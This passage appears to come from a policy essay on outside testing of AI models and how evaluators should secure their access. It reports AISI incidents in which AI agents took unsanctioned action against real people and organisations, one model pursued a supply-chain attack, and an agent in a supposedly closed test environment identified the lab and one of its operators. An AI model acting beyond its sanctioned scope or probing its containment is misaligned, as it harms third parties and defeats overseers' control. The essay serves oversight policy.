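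Testers can also cause harm directly, because they often work with the safeguards off. In 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. It later disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models, Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. In April AISI had reported that an agent in a supposedly closed test environment worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research.

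These cases aren't a reason to stop outside testing, because a developer's own staff need the same dangerous versions of a model and can make the same mistakes. AISI published an account of what happened, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to be done. But a law that gives testers full access should also require them to protect that access as well as the developer does.

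Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can read the design on the company's own computers and take nothing away, whereas an outside agency usually needs a copy. Embedded evaluators would still have to report what they found. A list of attacks that worked is dangerous even without the design, so their reports would need protection until the developer had fixed the weaknesses.
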